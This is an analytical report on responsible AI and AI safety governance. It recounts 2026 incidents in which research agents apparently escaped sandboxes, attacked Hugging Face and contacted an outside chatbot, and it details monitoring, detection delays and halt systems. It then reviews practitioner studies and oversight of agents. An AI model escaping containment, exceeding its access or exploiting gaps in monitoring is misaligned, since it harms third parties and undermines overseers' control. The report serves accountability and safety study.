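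The tests also created the danger. A company gives a model hard hacking tasks with few safeguards to learn the worst it can do. This is sensible only if the sandbox can contain the model, and more capable models are both more important to test and harder to contain.

METR had warned of this gap 18 months before the break-in. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who use them. A powerful model can harm the public while its developer is still training it or using it internally. METR compared AI development with research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories need strong security long before anyone has a product to sell. It still supported testing before release, which can prevent misuse by customers, but it also called for earlier tests, internal monitoring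 and more disclosure.

An impact assessment could cover some of this if a company wrote one for the test itself. The assessors could have asked what a model with hacking skills might reach if it left the sandbox, and who would notice, without having to predict that agents would attack Hugging Face in particular.

### Three stages instead of one launch

On November 18, OpenAI published its new approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. This table condenses *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed account of the document by 日本時事新聞.

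| Stage | What changes | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, without live internet access | isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | the model can reach the internet, internal messages and source code | alignment, automated classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | many more people use the model, some of whom want to cause harm | alignment, classifiers and later investigation of suspicious accounts |

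The review before staff use is probably the most useful addition. OpenAI describes the start of staff use as a major change in risk, because the model's actions can directly affect the systems the company uses to develop its AI. Before staff can use a model, OpenAI now tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions and whether its written reasoning reveals bad intentions.

OpenAI paused some of its model training twice in 2026 and then tightened its rules. In August it announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. Then on September 20 a research agent used a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training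 after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch had failed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers to internet access.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the new halt system, which stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system works without researchers having to build a stop function into their own programs, and it also stops the output if Control Room breaks down.

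The 35 seconds start only after a person or an automated system decides to stop the job. That decision is now automatic if a monitor detects a model on the internet. For other severe alerts, rules from August give staff up to 30 minutes to show that the alert is false before they are expected to pause the work. If detection takes 15 minutes, as it did in September, an agent could therefore keep working for about 45 minutes. Speeding up detection and decisions would now help more than speeding up the shutdown itself.

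OpenAI also wants a written safety argument before it continues any of its most advanced reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines a safety case as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that those for AI are not yet as rigorous as those in the other two fields. A safety case for the July test would have had to argue that the sandbox would hold, and the team that saw agents online in May had evidence against that claim.

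OpenAI's own advisory group can check the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the advisory group settles disagreements. 日本時事新聞 adds that OpenAI promises to disclose safeguard failures where possible and appropriate, whether or not they cause harm. That would improve on the Medicare case, but "appropriate" leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion, and the policy as described sets no deadline for telling a victim.

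METR wants outsiders to investigate the causes of agents' misbehaviour as well as the behaviour itself. According to The Decoder, it wants them to examine whether the agents learned to misbehave in particular training runs, and whether the developer's planned changes would fix the causes. The August investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover OpenAI's planned changes, so the public has to rely mainly on the company's own assurance that they work.

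### California and the European Union

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state calls the attack on Hugging Face a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The alerts in May and June could help the state show that OpenAI had reason to expect trouble. OpenAI can answer that the agents used flaws nobody knew about and that the company did not yet understand what the early signs meant. No court has ruled on the claim.

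By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August, but The Next Web reports that some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover this kind of testing.

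Their argument rests on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI intended its agents to stay in a sandbox, but they acted on real companies' servers, and the Act doesn't make clear whether a sandbox test becomes a real-world test when the agents escape. If the exemption applies, a developer would have fewer duties under the Act towards Hugging Face than towards its own customers.

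Australia's government has set up a taskforce and plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

### Whether responsible AI and AI safety should merge

Before AI agents, a company could plausibly keep the two fields apart, because a model escaping its developer's control was still a future problem. In July 2026 a model escaped, and OpenAI faced problems familiar to people in both fields. It had to find out why the agents disobeyed, close the security holes, notify the victims and decide who could stop the next test.

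That overlap is the practical case for a merger. A company would test each agent once, keep one set of logs and send every serious alert to one team. It might also have fewer gaps like the one in July, when one team's observations never reached the people leading another team's response. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes this broad view of safety, listing both cyberattacks and inequality caused by biased outputs among the risks that a company should identify, analyse and reduce.

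For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed published safety research and found that much of it deals with practical problems in existing systems. They argue that defining the field by the risk of human extinction drives away people who could contribute. In a 2021 paper, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued that researchers worried about present harms and those worried about future harms could support the same policies without agreeing on why those policies matter.

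Other researchers fear that the most dramatic risks will take most of the attention. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected that an open letter calling for a pause in training powerful AI dwelt on hypothetical dangers and neglected existing harms, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker made a similar objection about military AI in 2024. They argued that the debate over whether models might help someone build chemical or nuclear weapons had drawn attention away from the use of AI in surveillance and targeting.

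The Hugging Face attack weakens one part of the first objection, since agents escaping their developer's control is no longer hypothetical. The worry about attention remains, because bias already gets less attention than it did at Britain's AI Security Institute and in Anthropic's September system card. A company under investigation for an escaped agent will also find it easier to get money for sandboxes than for a study of who its hiring tool rejects.

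The work also differs because an incident team responds to alerts, and a biased hiring tool may never trigger one. The Google employees who resigned over military contracts objected to the customer, and a better sandbox would not have resolved that objection.

A company could reasonably use the same agent tests, monitoring and incident team for the two fields. But it should keep separate staff and money for discrimination, working conditions and the choice of customers, and let those staff take a case to senior management without waiting for an alert.

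## What studies of practitioners found

A company can give its responsible AI staff direct access to senior management and still ignore them. Outsiders seldom see what happens in a review, so researchers have mostly relied on interviews with the people who do the work.

### Three early studies

Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies for *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). They held interviews, drafted a fairness checklist and revised it after two rounds of workshops. They involved practitioners because checklists designed without input from their users had failed in other fields. In the 1980s, misused checklists led to several airline crashes, and researchers found that pilots skipped or combined items they thought they had already covered.

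Employees who happened to care about fairness improvised most of the fairness work that participants described. One data scientist said the team had no process, but sometimes an engineer noticed something that looked unfair and colleagues talked it over. Another participant felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel" for raising such problems. Many hoped that a checklist would let junior employees speak up without being seen as troublemakers.

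Some also feared that teams would tick the boxes and stop thinking, as had happened with security checklists. The finished checklist therefore contains no numerical thresholds. Teams are meant to examine their plans for possible harm and set their own criteria, which leaves them with a lot of work. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a follow-up by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, notes that general-purpose tools are sometimes not specific enough to use.

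In late 2019 Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States, for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Eleven did responsible AI work voluntarily on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Their employers usually acted only after bad publicity or because they feared it. Some interviewees got managers' attention by asking what would happen if ProPublica found out. Most wanted companies to require a responsible AI review before releasing a new feature, as Microsoft now does for generative AI.

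For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Many others refused, often because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The interviewees said their colleagues were generally friendly, but they themselves had little power and relied on persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help product teams make a better product.

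The risk of speaking up fell on individuals. An interviewee whom the researchers call Dave started the ethics work at one company but left because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel a launch. He would have had no protection. Interviewees said this pressure was often worse for people from marginalised groups, who tended to care most about the work. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru.

All three studies recruited some participants through personal contacts, and people with bad experiences may have been especially keen or especially afraid to talk. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how companies block this work but poor evidence of how often they do. Some of the details are also out of date, since later studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues more often found dedicated roles and set procedures.

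### How companies block the work

The obstacles come more from how companies organise and reward work than from hostility. For example, a product manager who is judged on releasing a feature by the end of the quarter may support a three-week fairness test and still skip it. A former employee of a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that nobody opposed her suggestions, but teams said they had no time before launch. "I get paid to go fast," a software engineer told Madaio and colleagues, adding that competitors released something new every week.

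A manager under that pressure also has a reason to put off asking for a review. Ali and colleagues found that teams often consulted ethics staff after training a model and just before releasing it. By then a team can still add a filter or a warning, but collecting better data would mean training the model again. The reviewers then look like the cause of the delay, which probably makes the next team even less keen to consult them. Interviewees had better experiences when they saw a product at the design stage and could influence its direction.

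Many ethics staff were responsible for finding problems but had no authority to get them fixed. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company was well managed and ethical problems rarely came up. Academics had repeatedly criticised that company's algorithms for racial bias. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody carried out. That figure could include auditors whose clients ignored only one recommendation, so it doesn't show that clients ignore most recommendations.

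At a workshop run by Rakova and colleagues, several groups proposed a veto that no other consideration could override. This would give reviewers enough authority, but they might use the veto too often if they lose nothing from a delay. A company could instead let a senior executive overrule the reviewers, provided the executive does so in writing and takes responsibility for the result.

Practitioners also find it hard to get credit for preventing harm. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had no measure that captured the effect of their work, and those in product teams often had to describe that effect as clicks or new users. Ali and colleagues interviewed an intern whose job was to prove that a platform would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw strong enough evidence to prove this, and without that evidence the company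 kept putting engagement first.

Companies can easily count activity, such as Google's 350 red-teaming exercises or Microsoft's 2,500 reviews. If a company judged its reviewers by such numbers, ten quick approvals would look better than one long review that changed a product's design. Some of Madaio's participants worried about the same problem with individual checklist items, since a team can meet a numerical target without making its product fairer.

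Reorganisations make these problems worse. One intern told Ali and colleagues about having three bosses in three months. Employees without formal authority depend on knowing whom to ask, and they lose those contacts when the company moves people elsewhere.

### The cuts at Twitter and Meta

Rumman Chowdhury, who worked on the Rakova study, later led a team at Twitter that studied the ethics of the company's algorithms. In 2021 the team found that the software Twitter used to crop pictures slightly favoured white people over Black people and women over men. Twitter began showing many pictures uncropped, and the team held a contest that paid outsiders to find further bias. In November 2022, days after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter laid off about half its staff, including all but one member of the team, according to press reports.

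A year later The Information reported that Meta was breaking up its Responsible AI team, founded in 2019. Most members moved to the division that builds generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said the members would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company. Business Insider had already reported that layoffs had shrunk the team and that it had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before carrying out a project.

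Critics saw these cuts, like the closure of Microsoft's ethics and society team, as companies abandoning the work. Companies usually answer that product teams now do it. The critics' view is much more convincing for Twitter, because nearly all the specialists left and the company named no successors. At Meta, the specialists kept their jobs, so the work could have moved to product teams.

Specialists inside product teams see designs earlier but may report to a manager who is rewarded for launching on time. The same tradeoff applied when Google moved its responsibility teams. The arrangement is most likely to work if the specialists can also take a problem to someone outside the product team.

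The best evidence would be what happened to particular tasks. For example, if Meta's old team compared a model's error rates across groups, outsiders could ask whether anyone ran the same comparison on the next model, who received the results and whether the design changed. It would also help to know how much time the transferred staff still spend on this work. Companies rarely publish any of this. Meta's lower score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index fits the first reading, but Meta may do more than it discloses.

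### Ethics washing

Madaio and colleagues define ethics washing as a rhetorical commitment to AI ethics without concrete action to support it. Critics can find plenty of evidence for this charge in the early interviews. Companies published principles while volunteers did the responsible AI work in their spare time, and they praised employees for raising concerns without giving them the power to act.

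Ali and colleagues think the charge is too simple. They found that ethics staff did get products changed, but success depended on personal relationships and on who happened to be on the product team. One interviewee said her team would not have existed without some support from leadership. Public commitments can also give employees an argument to use inside the company, because breaking a published promise is more embarrassing than never having made one.

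The strongest reply is that companies have sometimes given up sales. Microsoft stopped selling software that claimed to recognise emotions, and Google turned down a lender that wanted help choosing borrowers. A company interested only in appearances would have little reason to give up a sale, particularly one the public didn't know about. But both companies have also abandoned or weakened commitments that became inconvenient, so it makes more sense to judge each promise separately than to call a whole company sincere or insincere.

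The argument about ethics washing overlooks a way that even a sincere company can fail. Ali and colleagues borrow the term "decoupling" from sociology to describe gaps between what an organisation announces, what its staff do and what results. In the simplest case, a company requires reviews that nobody carries out. Staff may also carry out every review conscientiously without anyone knowing whether the reviews prevent harm.

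### What agents change

Organisations that use AI agents have widely adopted approval steps, though the results of this practice are still uncertain. The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) is based on interviews with practitioners at 25 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, across 11 countries. Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama (2026) report in *Putting agentic AI systems to work* that none of these organisations said it gave agents unrestricted autonomy, and that many used approval steps.

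PyTorchKR's *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), a detailed summary of OECD interviews with 25 organisations posted on a Korean developers' forum, says the organisations typically required approval for irreversible actions, such as payments and deleting data. It adds that the OECD contacted 74 organisations to find the 25, nine of which were Japanese. OpenAI is not listed as a participant. The sample includes only organisations that already study or use agents and were willing to talk, so less careful ones could easily be missing.

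Agents are also making oversight part of ordinary jobs. PyTorchKR describes one arrangement in which an agent reads a customer's question, searches the company's documents and drafts a reply, which a support worker corrects and sends. According to Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, organisations mostly use agents for tasks like this, where the steps are fairly structured, someone can check the result, and mistakes are limited or reversible. Agents that combine market data and company filings for financial analysts were mostly still in trials.

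The support worker now does a small part of responsible AI work, probably without the title, and can face the same obstacles as the specialists. If the company rewards workers for the number of questions they answer per hour, careful checking will cost the worker money. Interviewees also reported that agents performed worse in languages other than English. A worker who handles questions in those languages would have more mistakes to catch in the same time.

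Oversight becomes harder when agents deal with other agents. Some organisations in the OECD study are testing agents that coordinate supply chains between companies, but how to divide responsibility between organisations remains unsettled. Suppose a shop's agent is buying 500 cups, and a supplier's agent offers "500 units" without saying that each unit is a box of ten. The shop receives 5,000 cups, and each company's records show that its agent followed its rules. An employee who approved the order would have caught the mistake only if the request showed the unit size. An agent may also treat another agent's message as permission, as one did during the attack on Hugging Face.

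In a survey of 2,102 executives by the consultancy BCG (2025) and MIT Sloan Management Review, 35% of companies were already exploring AI agents and another 44% planned to use them soon, but few had developed management frameworks to keep up. BCG sells advice on this subject, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

Margaret Mitchell, who now works at Hugging Face, doubts that adding a human reviewer is enough. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that companies tell users to check an agent's work but give them almost no means of doing it well. They also cite research suggesting that people's critical thinking gets worse after long use of automated systems. If so, the same approval step could become less effective over time. They want developers to treat the needs of the person overseeing an agent as seriously as the agent's abilities,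 and companies to help their staff keep the skills that oversight requires. Their position paper draws on earlier research and does not test how well current approval steps work.

### Evidence that the practices reduce harm

Very few studies test whether responsible AI practices reduce harm. The three early studies recorded what practitioners said about their work, and the OECD's interviewers did not independently measure the benefits that organisations reported. The OECD's December 2026 figures are also self-reported.

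*Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), by Bo Cowgill and colleagues, reports an experiment, unlike Raji and Buolamwini's 2019 re-audit. The researchers asked about 400 AI engineers to write programs that predicted people's maths performance. They randomly chose which engineers received better training data and which got reminders or technical advice about bias, then compared the programs. Biased data was the main cause of biased predictions, which supports the practitioners in Holstein's study who wanted help with their data more than new algorithms. But the engineers were working on a set task, without a company's launch date or customers.

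Studies of surgical checklists show why a practice should be tested by its results as well as by compliance. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that introduced a 19-item safety checklist. The Canadian province of Ontario later required hospitals to report publicly on their use of such checklists, and they reported very high compliance. But in 2014 David Urbach and colleagues found that deaths in 101 of those hospitals had fallen only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance.

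A large technology company could run a similar test on its own reviews without leaving any product unreviewed. It could review a random half of its new products at the design stage and the rest at the usual time, then count how many in each group had a serious problem emerge in the year after release. If early review cut the share of products with such a problem from 4% to 2%, the company would need about 1,140 products in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total, 2,280, is slightly fewer than Microsoft reviewed between July 2025 and June 2026. Smaller companies could combine their results, or have outside testers score every product for errors, which would require fewer products than counting rare failures.
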